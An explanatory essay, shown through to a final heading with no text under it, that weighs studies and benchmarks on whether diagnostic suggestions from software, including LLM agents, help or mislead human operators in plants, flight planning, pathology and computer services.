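In spring 1991, a team at the OECD Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested DISKET, a program from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute that diagnoses faults by applying stored rules. Nuclear plant operators worked on a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor. According to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*, the operators diagnosed faults better with DISKET than without it.

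DISKET also changed how operators searched. Its users followed a "direct and narrowed" strategy, while operators without it searched much more broadly. This seems to conflict with the claim that suggestions help by widening the search. Both could be true if the program covered many possible faults and the operator then looked closely at the few it proposed. The combined search would be wide, but the operator would search less widely herself and be less likely to find a fault that DISKET had missed.

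A second laboratory study gives a better idea of when an aid is useful. Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, built a program that detected faults in a simulated nuclear plant and inferred their causes and consequences. They thought it might make operators perform worse, either by leaving them too little to think about if they only had to follow advice, or by giving them too much if they had to understand and check one more system.

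In a model of an ordinary control room, one group of operators used the program and a control group did not. The aided operators did better on malfunctions caused by several failures at once and on malfunctions they had not practised in training. An operator's own list of explanations is likely to be incomplete in both situations, so this result is some of the most direct support for the argument that people test only the explanations they think of.

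In a later nuclear experiment, Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students a program that helped them choose the right procedure for an abnormal plant condition. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results as 25 per cent fewer errors and 25 per cent less time to decide. Matching a procedure to a set of symptoms is close to diagnosis, although the program suggested procedures rather than causes.

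Mietkiewicz and colleagues ran the comparison in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them doing master's degrees in chemical engineering. All had on-screen procedures for each alarm, and the 25 in the aided group also had a suggestion box that named the probable fault and recommended actions, such as setting the nitrogen flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour. A probabilistic model of the plant identified the fault and chose a safe range for each setting, and a separate learning program picked an exact value within that range.

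Each participant faced three faults:

1. The automatic control of nitrogen flowing into a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the flow by hand before the pressure fell too far.
2. The main nitrogen supply failed. The operator had to switch to a backup that took two minutes to start, and slow a pump in the meantime.
3. A cooling control failed in a way that nobody could fix from the control room. The operator had to call the supervisor and then keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague made the repair.

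The table gives average times in seconds for 21 people in each group. Reaction time is the time until the operator took the first step, such as switching a valve to manual, and response time is the time until she made the correction.

| Fault | Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Significant at the 5 per cent level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nitrogen control | Reaction | 276 | 107 | Yes |
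| 1. Nitrogen control | Response | 339 | 259 | No |
| 2. Nitrogen supply | Reaction | 267 | 63 | Yes |
| 2. Nitrogen supply | Response | 361 | 155 | Yes |
| 3. Cooling control | Reaction | 190 | 117 | No |
| 3. Cooling control | Response | 788 | 680 | No |

The aided group was faster on every measure, but on the hardest fault the difference could easily be due to chance. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people's behaviour varied too much in that scenario for a clear result. The two nitrogen results are large, but they are close to a best case because the researchers built their model of the plant around the three faults in the experiment. Operators in a working plant will also meet faults that nobody modelled.

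The evidence that suggestions reduce workload is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Total scores on a standard six-scale questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups, and frustration was the only scale that was lower with the suggestions. If six independent scales each have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one. The aided group's heart rates were also somewhat lower, but the difference was only borderline significant.

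The aided group was faster, but the suggestions may have reduced their awareness of what the plant was doing and what it would do next. When the researchers interrupted participants with questions during the task, the aided group scored clearly lower. Mietkiewicz and colleagues think these participants relied too much on the suggestion box, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but learned more about the situation. A questionnaire in which participants rated their own awareness after each fault showed no difference between the groups. People who followed the suggestions may not have realised how much they had missed, or the questionnaire and the questions asked during the task may have measured different things.

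Abbas and colleagues analysed data from 47 participants with the same plant and the same faults, and concluded the opposite in their abstract, that the suggestions increased awareness. They averaged each person's results over all the faults, which would hide any difference between easy and hard faults. Two overlapping teams disagree about the direction of the effect, so a loss of awareness is a plausible risk but not an established result.

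### Evidence from live computer services

Students in simulator experiments know that there is no real danger. Large computing companies can provide thousands of real incidents and engineers who have to resolve them, which these experiments lack.

Meta's DrP is the largest case. Engineers there used to investigate each kind of alert by following written instructions, which often went out of date. With DrP, a team writes its investigation steps as a program, called an analyzer. When an alert fires, the analyzer queries the relevant data, compares regions, versions and time series, and calls the analyzers of services that the team's own service depends on. Some analyzers also rank recent code changes as suspects. The findings usually appear on the engineer's alert page within a few minutes. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) reports over 2,000 analyzers, more than 300 teams and about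 50,000 runs a day.

In December 2025 Meta announced that DrP had shortened the time to resolve incidents by 20 to 80 per cent. The two figures come from different comparisons. For the lower one, Somani and colleagues compared incidents at Meta over more than a year that were serious enough for a formal review. The average time from detection to resolution was 20 per cent shorter when engineers used DrP than when they used other tools. The tool wasn't assigned at random, and a team can write an analyzer only for a problem it already knows how to investigate. The DrP group may therefore contain more familiar faults, which engineers would have resolved sooner anyway. Somani and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't remove every such difference, but argue that the number and variety of teams partly compensates.

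The higher figure comes from comparing teams before and after they adopted DrP. Of the eight teams in the published table, the most improved went from an average of 622 hours to 97, a fall of 84 per cent, and the least improved from 287 hours to 267, or 7 per cent. Comparing each team with itself removes lasting differences between teams, such as expertise, but not the effect of timing. A team is most likely to look for a new tool after a run of slow incidents, and its next run would probably be faster even without one. A single incident that lasted months could also have raised the 622-hour average a lot, and the table doesn't include the number of incidents.

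Somani and colleagues also claim that teams with at least 10 analyzers cut their times by 50 to 80 per cent. Their table doesn't support this. The team that improved by 7 per cent had 12 analyzers. Another team, with 23, went from 44.3 hours to 28.4, a fall of 36 per cent rather than the 56 per cent listed in the table.

Some of the case studies measure diagnosis, the part of the work that suggestions are supposed to shorten, more directly than total resolution time does. One group used DrP to find faulty prediction models at Meta, and the median time to isolate one fell from three hours to 30 minutes, though this example also comes from the tool's makers.

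A smaller study from Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, includes more of its data. D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, gave eight engineers an assistant based on a language model. It read each new ticket, looked up the team's runbooks (written instructions for handling known problems), searched the logs and posted a probable root cause with a confidence level and recommended actions. The median wait for its first comment was 36 seconds. In the second half of the study, the assistant also compared its first answer with the eventual resolution, and it proposed changes to the runbooks.

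D'Antonio and Xie report that resolution times fell in their study of 232 tickets over 17 weeks, but the average time was longer in the second phase than in the first. For tickets from automatic alarms, dividing the total days open by the number of tickets gives 4.2 days per ticket in the first phase and 4.7 in the second. For tickets from customers, the average rose from 7.8 days to 9.6. The weekly average for alarm tickets did fall during the first phase, from 12.9 days in the third week to 0.7 in the eighth, but it had been only 2.7 days in the first week, and it rose again in the second phase, reaching 8.8 days in that phase's seventh week.

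These figures don't show that the assistant slowed anyone down either. It ran from the first week and no team worked without it, so there is no baseline for comparison. Twice as many tickets also arrived in the second phase as in the first. D'Antonio and Xie say they would need a much longer study to measure the effect on resolution time, and regret that their ticketing system couldn't record the time to diagnosis. The engineers liked the assistant and wanted to keep it, as the Venus Express controllers did with DrMUST.

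### What the averages hide

The main objection to this evidence is that a before-and-after figure or a maker's success story doesn't show what happens when the suggestion is wrong. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a diagnosis takes 100 minutes without help, 70 with a correct suggestion and 120 with a wrong one. If four suggestions in five are correct, the average is 80 minutes:

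$$0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 120 = 80$$

The tool's makers could truthfully report a 20 per cent saving, although operators would have been better off without the tool in one in five incidents. With these numbers, the average improves as long as more than 40 per cent of suggestions are correct. Average resolution time also leaves out any harm other than delay. A website team that follows a false lead may lose an hour, but a plant operator who acts on one could damage equipment.

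Supporters can fairly reply that an average measured in live services should already include the time engineers lost to a tool's mistakes. Somani and colleagues acknowledge that DrP produces false positives and negatives, and say this was one reason Meta gave up its original aim of full automation and had engineers validate the findings. But they classified incidents by the tools that engineers recorded using. If engineers didn't record using DrP when its finding was useless, some of its failures would be counted as incidents handled without it.

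Their measure of effort has a related problem. They compared the number of steps in three investigations and found 4 to 20 times fewer with DrP, because they counted only one step for the engineer, reading the result. Validating the result takes more steps, so the savings are largest for an engineer who accepts it without checking, which is automation bias if the result is wrong.

None of these studies reports deliberately giving operators wrong suggestions and measuring how they responded. The summaries of DISKET, of Sassen and colleagues' experiment and of the 2012 nuclear study describe only comparisons of working with and without the aid. The lists produced in the DrMUST trials included effects, but the controllers recognised that these were not causes.

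Wrong suggestions arose on their own in the Amazon study. When an undocumented internal library caused an incident, the assistant retrieved a loosely related runbook about dependency problems. The engineer on call ignored it and found the cause by intuition. Another time, the assistant proposed adding a runbook step to check a log file that didn't exist, and a reviewer rejected the change. Neither suggestion was followed, but D'Antonio and Xie don't report how many suggestions were wrong or how many of those the engineers followed. The engineers had also helped to write the software they were looking after, so they were unusually well placed to spot a bad answer. D'Antonio and Xie count it as a benefit that engineers with the assistant tended to converge on similar solutions, but this helps only when the shared solution is right.

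The formaldehyde experiment included some wrong suggestions, almost by accident. When the nitrogen supply failed, the software first identified the control valve as the cause, then corrected this at its next check, ten seconds later. The aided group still had its largest advantage on that fault, so a wrong suggestion may do little harm if the software corrects it quickly. For the cooling fault, the software first recommended a manual adjustment that couldn't work, and recommended calling the supervisor only after that failed. This was the fault where suggestions brought no significant benefit. But the unaided group was also meant to try that adjustment first, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the wrong suggestion from the difficulty of the fault.

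## The case that suggestions mislead operators

Critics of these tools argue that a suggested cause can change how an operator investigates a problem. A pump operator who reads "worn impeller" may check the motor's vibration record but never look at the inlet pressure. She may not think of other explanations, may take an ambiguous flow reading as a sign of wear, and may stop looking as soon as the impeller seems a good enough answer. Each of these effects would make her less likely to notice that the software is wrong.

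### Thirty pilots and a bad route

An experiment on planning, which is a different task from diagnosis, provides evidence on all four effects. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around storms while thinking aloud. The pilots had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. Each used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots to a version:

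- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the pilot had both tools, and the computer had already proposed a route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

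Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. The researchers chose the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the program handled it badly. The program treated the forecast as certain, so the first route it proposed ran east between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. A route to the west was better, although part of it was turbulent. One of the ten sketching pilots chose the eastern route, compared with three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group.

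Those numbers are small. If the program had made no difference, a gap at least as wide as one against four would still occur about 30 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Layton and colleagues nevertheless took the 40 per cent in the automatic group as a serious warning. The pilots' spoken reasoning is more informative than the count because it shows how some of them came to accept the route.

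### Which data the operator opens

The claim that a suggestion changes which data people open has little support. Layton and colleagues recorded which weather displays each pilot looked at, and the groups barely differed. In the San Antonio case, all 30 pilots opened the radar map. Five pilots in the sketching group and five in the automatic group checked the winds, but only one in the on-request group did.

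The pilots who sketched their own routes looked at the map more closely than the others did. In the first case, a flight from Portland, they had to build the route one leg at a time. To choose the leg that passed the forecast storm, they zoomed in, saw how near the direct line came to it, and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Six of these ten pilots took a wider detour than the computer's. Of the 20 pilots in the other two groups, 18 judged the computer's route on the national map, where it looked fine, and 18 accepted it.

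Both detours were reasonable that day, so nobody in the first case was misled. But a quick look at a large map is a poor way to check a route that depends on an uncertain forecast. Even the researchers, who had predicted that automatic proposals would make pilots think less about uncertainty, didn't realise that the prediction applied to the first case until the sketching pilots steered wide.

Pilots also missed data when they had no suggestion. In the second case, three pilots in the sketching group never opened the wind map. Four pilots in that group went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel than going north. All ten pilots who had an automatic proposal went north.

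### Which explanations come to mind

In route planning, the counterpart of another explanation is another way round the storm. Layton and colleagues counted the pilots who worked out full routes of more than one kind, such as one to the north and one to the south:

| Case | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. From Portland | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2. Headwinds to the south | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
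| 3. Poor automatic proposal | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4. Isolated storm near Dallas | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The first two cases fit the critics' account, since pilots who received a route considered fewer alternatives. The third case contradicts it, because nine of the ten pilots with the automatic proposal also worked out a different kind of route. This was more than in either other group, and the difference was statistically significant. Across all four cases, the automatic group did this 22 times and the sketching group 23 times.

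The automatic group may have had a head start on this count, because one route was already on the screen when they began and they needed to add only one more. Even so, the pilots who took the bad route had usually seen a better one. Their failure differs from that of the DISKET users at Halden, who narrowed their search. A longer list of possible causes won't be enough to protect operators who fail as these pilots did.

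### How the operator reads later evidence

In the San Antonio case, several pilots in the automatic group went wrong when they compared routes. They looked at the eastern route the computer proposed, then generated a western one, which they rejected because a display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes on its last third. They were less critical of the eastern route, which they kept even though the storms on either side of it could move, a worse drawback than the turbulence. Nothing in their spoken reasoning indicates that they considered this possibility.

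Pilots can make this mistake without a suggestion. The one sketching pilot who flew east chose the route in a similar way, picking each next waypoint based on a single local consideration and never comparing the two directions as a whole.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) provides cleaner evidence, though from a much simpler task. In the experiment, 169 psychology students looked at pictures of invented tissue samples made of dark and light cells. They had learned to diagnose a fictitious disease by which colour was in the majority. Half of them also saw a label from a supposed AI, which was correct for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the ten that were 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light. Students could see the right answer in the picture, but those with labels still misjudged 2.21 of these ten samples on average, against 0.69 for those without.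 Individual scores varied so much that a minority of students probably made most of the extra errors.

That result alone doesn't show whether the students misread the picture or ignored it and copied the label. In a later experiment in the same series, participants who had worked with the biased labels then classified samples without them, and they made the same errors as the AI had. With no label to copy, they must have been reading the samples differently or applying a rule they had picked up from the labels. A plant operator knows far more about her pumps than these students knew about an invented disease, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over. But the experiment suggests that wrong advice from software could affect how an operator diagnoses faults even when the software is switched off.

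### When the search stops

Operators can also stop searching because they have a suggestion to fall back on. The pilots who rejected the western route saw no other plausible option, so they accepted the eastern one by default. Making people do all the work themselves also has drawbacks. The sketching pilots had no suggestion to fall back on, and two of them drew or began six routes each before settling. A third flew east around the entire storm system, which used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route.

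The evidence is weakest for the claim that suggestions make people stop considering alternatives early. Layton and colleagues don't report how long each pilot took or measure when he stopped considering alternatives, so the evidence is what a few pilots said as they worked. People also stop early when the idea is their own. One sketching pilot in the second case took the first route he drew, without checking the winds.

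### Dispatchers and the timing of a proposal

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment conducted later with airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith et al. (1997) drew on data from 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots. They concluded that a recommendation that arrives early in a person's own evaluation influences both how she sees the situation and how she judges the alternatives. A poor recommendation can push her strongly towards a poor decision. This weakens the safeguard of keeping a person in charge of the final choice, which Smith et al. call the typical "safety valve" for software that fails in unforeseen situations.

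If suggestions mislead people because they come early, showing them later might reduce the harm. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder summarize this research and report that bad proposals appeared to hurt less when people had explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution. They also report that the flight-planning tool improved average performance but occasionally did harm when its proposals were poor. They were building a tool for military planners and set out to check whether exploring the problem first would help there too.

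The 1994 results from pilots are weak evidence that delaying a suggestion helps. Pilots in the on-request group could study the weather before they asked for a route, yet three of them took the bad one, compared with four of those who saw it at the start. The two versions also differed in the routes they could suggest. The automatic version always proposed the eastern route, but a pilot who allowed light turbulence and rain before asking would get the western one. To settle whether a delay helps, an experiment would have to change only when the suggestion appears.

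### Measuring the pull of a machine's answer

Pilots either took the computer's route or didn't. Anchoring is usually a matter of degree, so researchers measure it with judgements on a numerical scale. A person gives her own estimate, sees the machine's, and then gives a final one. If she starts at 20, sees 45 and ends at 30, she has moved 10 of the 25 points towards the machine, a weight of 0.4. This ratio breaks down when the two starting values are equal, because it then divides by zero. Researchers therefore often fit one equation to many judgements at once:

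$$\text{final judgement} = \text{constant} + a \times \text{own first judgement} + b \times \text{machine's value}$$

The weight b is how many points higher the final judgement is when the machine's value is one point higher and the person's own first judgement is the same. If b is 0, the machine's value does not affect the final judgement. If b is 1 and a is 0, people adopt the machine's value, apart from any constant shift.

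Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this method on 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an estimate from a working AI program, which was very accurate on about half of them and far off on many of the rest. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half the images.

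| Judgements | Weight on own first estimate (a) | Weight on machine's value (b) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Machine nearer the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Machine further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Overall, the experts gave the machine's value almost as much weight as their own. They gave it more weight under time pressure, and a separate measure of reliance also rose significantly. They gave it less weight when it was worse than their own estimate, but they didn't manage to disregard it.

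Suppose the true figure is 22 per cent, the expert first says 20 and the machine says 45. For cases where the machine was further from the truth, the fitted constant was 2.23, so the formula predicts a final judgement of

$$2.23 + 0.64 \times 20 + 0.30 \times 45 = 28.5$$

The expert's error has grown from 2 points to 6.5, and the estimate is now above 25 per cent, the minimum that one kind of DNA test needs. The laboratory might then run the test on a sample with too few tumour cells and wrongly report that a mutation is absent. If the true figure were 42 instead, the formula for good advice, with a constant of 0.76, would combine the same 20 and 45 into an estimate of about 39, cutting the error from 22 points to 3.

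In the experiment, experts followed the program from the right side of the 25 per cent line to the wrong side in 38 of the 560 aided judgements, or 7 per cent, and from the wrong side to the right one in 29 others. Harmful switches across the line that mattered therefore slightly outnumbered helpful ones, but the program made estimates more accurate overall. The average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

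These weights probably overstate the machine's influence, because no group judged the images a second time without the machine's help. Suppose the truth is 40 and an expert carelessly says 55. Two weeks later she looks again more carefully and says 42. If the machine's value was 38, she would seem to have moved 13 of the 17 points towards it, even if she had never seen it. People who are only correcting their own errors will appear to follow any machine that is roughly right. The same effect would exaggerate the contrast between good and bad advice in the table's last two rows, since a second look tends to bring people closer to good advice and further from bad. A group that repeated the task unaided would show how much of the 0.44 is due to the machine.

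### From a percentage to a cause

An estimate halfway between 20 and 45 per cent is sensible, but an operator has no halfway option between a worn impeller and a clogged strainer. Averaging can also cancel errors when one estimate is too high and the other too low, which can't happen with two wrong causes. A weight of 0.44 therefore doesn't mean that operators would adopt 44 per cent of wrong causes. The switches across the 25 per cent line are a closer parallel because they were changes between two categories, though the experts were still thinking in percentages. The operator can also collect another reading, whereas the pathologist had a single image.

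The resemblance is closer for how strongly the operator believes in each cause. She may think the impeller is 30 per cent likely to be the cause, read "worn impeller, 70 per cent" and settle on 50. Her belief has moved along a scale, and it affects what she checks next and how much contrary evidence she needs to change her mind. The pathology experiment can't establish whether experienced operators shift their beliefs this way, or by how much.

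### Counting the same evidence twice

Belief can also move too far for a reason that has nothing to do with when the suggestion appears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before looking at any readings the operator gives a pump fault a probability of 0.30. She then sees the pressure drop, which is three times as likely if the pump is faulty as it is if the pump is sound. This ratio of 3 is the likelihood ratio of the evidence. To apply it, she converts the probability to odds, multiplies, and converts back:

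$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 3 = 1.29, \qquad \frac{1.29}{1 + 1.29} = 0.56$$

The software then suggests the pump as the cause, based on the same pressure drop, but the operator treats this suggestion as a second, equally strong piece of evidence. She multiplies the odds by 3 again, which raises them to 3.86 and the probability to 0.79, although nothing new has happened in the plant. If a similar-episode match based on the same drop also appears and she counts it too, the probability rises to 0.92.

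The error continues to affect her as evidence comes in. Suppose the inlet pressure turns out to be low, and that this is three times as likely if the pump is sound as if it is faulty. This reading should exactly cancel the pressure drop and return her estimate to 0.30. Because she counted the drop twice, her estimate falls only to 0.56, and she still thinks the fault is more likely to be in the pump than elsewhere. She would look stubborn to an observer, even though she gave the new reading its full weight.

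Software can help even when it uses the same data as the operator. Cells in a crowded image are hard to count, so a machine's count is useful to a pathologist if the two make mistakes on different cells. A pressure of 5.2 bar is easy to read, so the software can contribute only better knowledge of what such drops usually mean. If its records show that the likelihood ratio is really 5, the operator should replace her estimate of 3 with 5, which gives a probability of 0.68. Multiplying the two ratios would wrongly give 0.87.

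None of the flight-planning, student or pathology experiments measured double counting directly, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that weights like theirs are hard to interpret when the person and the adviser have the same information. The risk for operators is therefore inferred from how the tools work. It is greatest when the screen doesn't show which readings led to a suggestion, because the operator then can't tell old evidence from new.

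### When it is reasonable to follow

Defenders of these tools reply that people should be influenced by an adviser who is usually right. Any movement towards the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune was a mistake because the number carried no information, but a diagnostic program's suggestion does carry some. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which the rational weight for independent, well-meant advice is about 50 per cent, and the weight people actually give it is around 30. The pathologists' 0.44 seems reasonable compared with the 50 per cent.

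The right weight depends on who is more accurate. If the person's errors and the machine's are independent and neither tends to err in one direction, the weight on the machine that gives the smallest average squared error is

$$b = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

where σ<sub>p</sub> and σ<sub>m</sub> are the typical sizes of the person's and the machine's errors. A person who is typically 15 points out should give a weight of 0.69 to a machine that is 10 points out, and 0.36 to one that is 20 points out.

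Without the machine, the experts' average error rose from 13.6 points to 15.3 when they had only ten seconds, while the time limit did not affect the machine. If average error is a fair stand-in for σ<sub>p</sub>, that decline in accuracy alone would justify raising the weight they gave the machine from 0.41 to about 0.47. They raised it to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the increase as stronger anchoring, but a sensible person who noticed that haste had made her less reliable would do roughly the same. The harm came in cases where the machine was wrong. Among the judgements that followed the machine to the wrong side of the line, the average error was 19 points without a time limit and 28 with one, though there were only 19 such judgements in each condition.

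The pilots have a similar defence. The automatic group had seen two good proposals before the San Antonio flight, so some trust was reasonable.

Sound weighting would differ from bias in how the weight changes from case to case. An operator who weights advice soundly trusts the software more on the kinds of fault where it has a good record, and less on a fault that is new to it. She relies less on a suggestion when a reading contradicts it. She gives little extra weight to a suggestion based on data she has already used, and she reaches the same conclusion whether she sees the suggestion before or after the evidence. She can't judge from her own confidence whether she is doing this. In the pathology experiment, experts relied on the machine more when they felt more confident in their aided answers, and those with more years of experience relied on it less.

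One pilot in the automatic group fails this standard fairly clearly. He had examined both routes to San Antonio and chosen the eastern one, which the computer had suggested. When the researchers questioned him afterwards, he said he would prefer the western route, though he had learned nothing new about the weather. However, the sketching pilot who chose the eastern route also said he would prefer the western one, and no computer had suggested the eastern route to him.

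## How often machine-suggested causes are right

The critics' case depends on suggestions being wrong, so on one view the dispute will fade as accuracy rises.

In 2024 Meta described a system that put the true cause among five candidates in 42 per cent of past investigations. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported a set-up that gave only one answer per case and got both the faulty component and the type of fault right 86 per cent of the time, on a demonstration online shop. The two tests differ too much for the gap to measure progress. In the second test, accuracy also depended on the program directing the language model's investigation. The same model, GLM-5.1, scored 81 per cent with a simpler program and 86 per cent inside Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. On a larger ticket-booking system, the same change raised the score from 55 to 67 per cent.

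Developers can therefore raise accuracy without a better model, and better models keep coming out. In October 2026, the monitoring software company Datadog released Scout 1.0, a model for diagnosing computer services. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) mention in *SREGym* that the release used their benchmark, but they don't give the model's score. Supporters can argue that operators misdiagnose faults too, so software can be worth following even if it makes mistakes.

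But average accuracy doesn't show which faults a tool gets wrong. A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time is less useful than it sounds if the other 5 per cent are unfamiliar faults, where operators most need help. Operators also can't guard against those errors if the tool presents every answer with the same confidence.

### Meta's system for ranking code changes

Many teams at Meta change the same large body of code, so when the website misbehaves, the cause may be any of thousands of recent changes. The 2024 system narrowed them down in three steps:

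1. Rules removed most of the changes and left a few hundred. They used facts such as who owned the code and which parts of it the affected systems ran.
2. A language model read up to 20 of the remaining changes at a time and picked the five likeliest in each batch.
3. The software pooled the chosen changes, divided them into new batches and repeated the process until five were left.

If the rules left 300 changes, the model would read 15 batches and keep 75 changes, then read four batches and keep 20, then read one last batch and keep five. Meta used batches because the model could take in only a limited amount of text at once, but the model will miss the true cause if it drops it in any round. Meta published no figures for each round, but a 75 per cent chance of keeping the true cause in each of three rounds would produce its overall result, since 0.75 cubed is about 0.42.

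The model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Meta first trained it on internal documents and code, then on about 5,000 examples based on past investigations. Each example listed 2 to 20 changes, including the one known to have caused the problem, and the information engineers had at the start, such as the investigation's title and the observed impact.

The 42 per cent comes from a backtest, in which Meta ran the software on past investigations using only the information available when each one began. Five changes picked at random from 300 would include the cause less than 2 per cent of the time, so the system did far better than chance. But in the other 58 per cent of investigations, all five suggested changes were wrong. Over 100 investigations, the system would suggest 500 changes, of which 42 would be right if each problem had a single cause.

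The figure is out of date, because the model was small even then and is now several generations old. Meta's warning that such a system could "suggest wrong root causes and mislead engineers" is less dated. Because of this risk, Meta wanted engineers to be able to reproduce each result themselves, and it withheld low-confidence answers.

### Easy faults and hard ones

Most of the newer tools are agents, meaning language models that choose which data to query, read the result and decide what to look at next. Wang and colleagues compared eleven models as agents. They caused faults in working copies of the online shop and the ticket system, confirmed that each fault had taken effect, and recorded the output of a set of diagnostic tools. They collected 754 cases covering 57 types of fault, and every agent investigated the same recorded evidence.

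With a simple investigation program and a limit of 20 steps, GLM-5.1 scored highest on the shop, at 78 per cent, and GPT-5 scored highest on the ticket system, at 68 per cent. All eleven models together averaged 59 per cent on the shop and 49 per cent on the ticket system.

On the ticket system, GPT-5 diagnosed 88 per cent of the easy faults, 89 per cent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. To create the hard faults, the researchers disturbed performance, for example by delaying network traffic. Every service could look healthy except for being slow, and the slowness spread between services. The best model on these faults, Qwen3.5-Plus, diagnosed 29 per cent of them. An engineer who had only seen GPT-5 succeed on ordinary faults would have had no warning that it would fail on all the hard ones.

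When Wang and colleagues gave three of the models records of successful investigations with matching symptoms, average accuracy rose from 70 to 79 per cent on the shop but fell from 58 to 56 per cent on the ticket system. They point out that different faults can produce the same symptoms, so a retrieved investigation may describe the wrong cause.

Clark and colleagues object to testing on recordings at all, because a recording leaves out the changing conditions that make live diagnosis difficult. They run their 90 problems on a live system and can add brief, harmless disturbances while the agent works, such as restarting an unrelated program. Wang and colleagues reply that the same fault behaves differently each time it runs live, so one agent may do better than another only because it was given a milder version. Recordings are therefore better for ranking agents, though live tests are closer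 to what an operator would experience.

In the live tests, the share of correct diagnoses ranged from 38.1 to 72.6 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, scored highest. When Clark and colleagues added the disturbances, its share fell to 62.6 per cent, and that of Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 70.0 to 59.3 per cent.

### Right answers without supporting evidence

An agent can also name the right cause without gathering all the evidence for it. For each recorded case, Wang and colleagues listed the facts needed to trace the symptom to its cause, allowing for alternative routes. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all of these facts in 33.1 per cent of the shop cases and 29.4 per cent of the ticket cases. Its accuracy was 68 per cent on both systems, so nearly half of its correct answers were missing some of the needed facts.

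In one shop case, an agent saw that the product catalogue's response time had jumped from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and it blamed a delay in the code. The code did contain an instruction to pause for three seconds, but the agent never opened the code. Wang and colleagues checked 100 such investigations by hand. In 73, the agent had stopped at an informative error message or event without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed between explanations that the evidence had not ruled out. Only five had reached the cause by a valid route that was missing from the researchers' list.

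An operator who checks such a suggestion will find equally thin evidence whether the guess was right or wrong, so she will have to carry out the missing steps herself. Better investigation programs can reduce the problem. In the comparison with GLM-5.1, Codex increased the share of cases with complete evidence from 68 to 83 per cent on the shop and from 38 to 81 per cent on the ticket system. It improved accuracy much less. Complete evidence also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Qwen3-14B, one of the smaller models, gathered everything it needed and still named the wrong cause in 21.7 per cent of the shop cases.

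### Agents that settle on the first anomaly

Agents are also prone to the anchoring that critics fear in operators. Clark and colleagues read records of the investigations and found that all the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault they were looking for, even if it was one of the harmless disturbances. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance.

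In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) examined how such habits relate to wrong answers. They ran six openly available models 48,000 times in total on 300 recorded faults from two systems, varying the inputs and the way the models worked. Each model received a set of alerts and information about how the system's components were connected, and had to name three possible causes. On one system, the best model included the right component and fault type among its three in 36 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for random guessing. On the other, which had more components and fault types, the best result was 9 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for random guessing.

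The team then had GPT-5 label 16 kinds of reasoning failure in 3,073 of the runs, and two of the researchers checked a sample of its labels. Anchoring, which they define as fixing on one explanation too early and neglecting others, was among the clearest signs of a wrong answer. Others were choosing evidence arbitrarily, repeating steps without making progress, and failing to revise a belief that later evidence contradicted. Each of these was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. But a difficult fault could cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer, so preventing anchoring might improve accuracy by less than 15 points.

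More data sometimes lowered accuracy. When Riddell and colleagues removed the alerts about requests passing between services, accuracy usually rose, by up to 7 points. The models had relied mainly on which service called which and missed other connections, such as which programs shared a machine.

An agent's anchoring can pass to the operator in a way that is hard to detect. Suppose an agent investigating the pump fixes on the impeller and queries only the vibration and the motor current. Its report would contain real readings, but only ones about the impeller, and would omit the fact that the agent never checked the inlet pressure. An operator could check every reading in the report and find no error.

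### Why test scores can overstate accuracy in service

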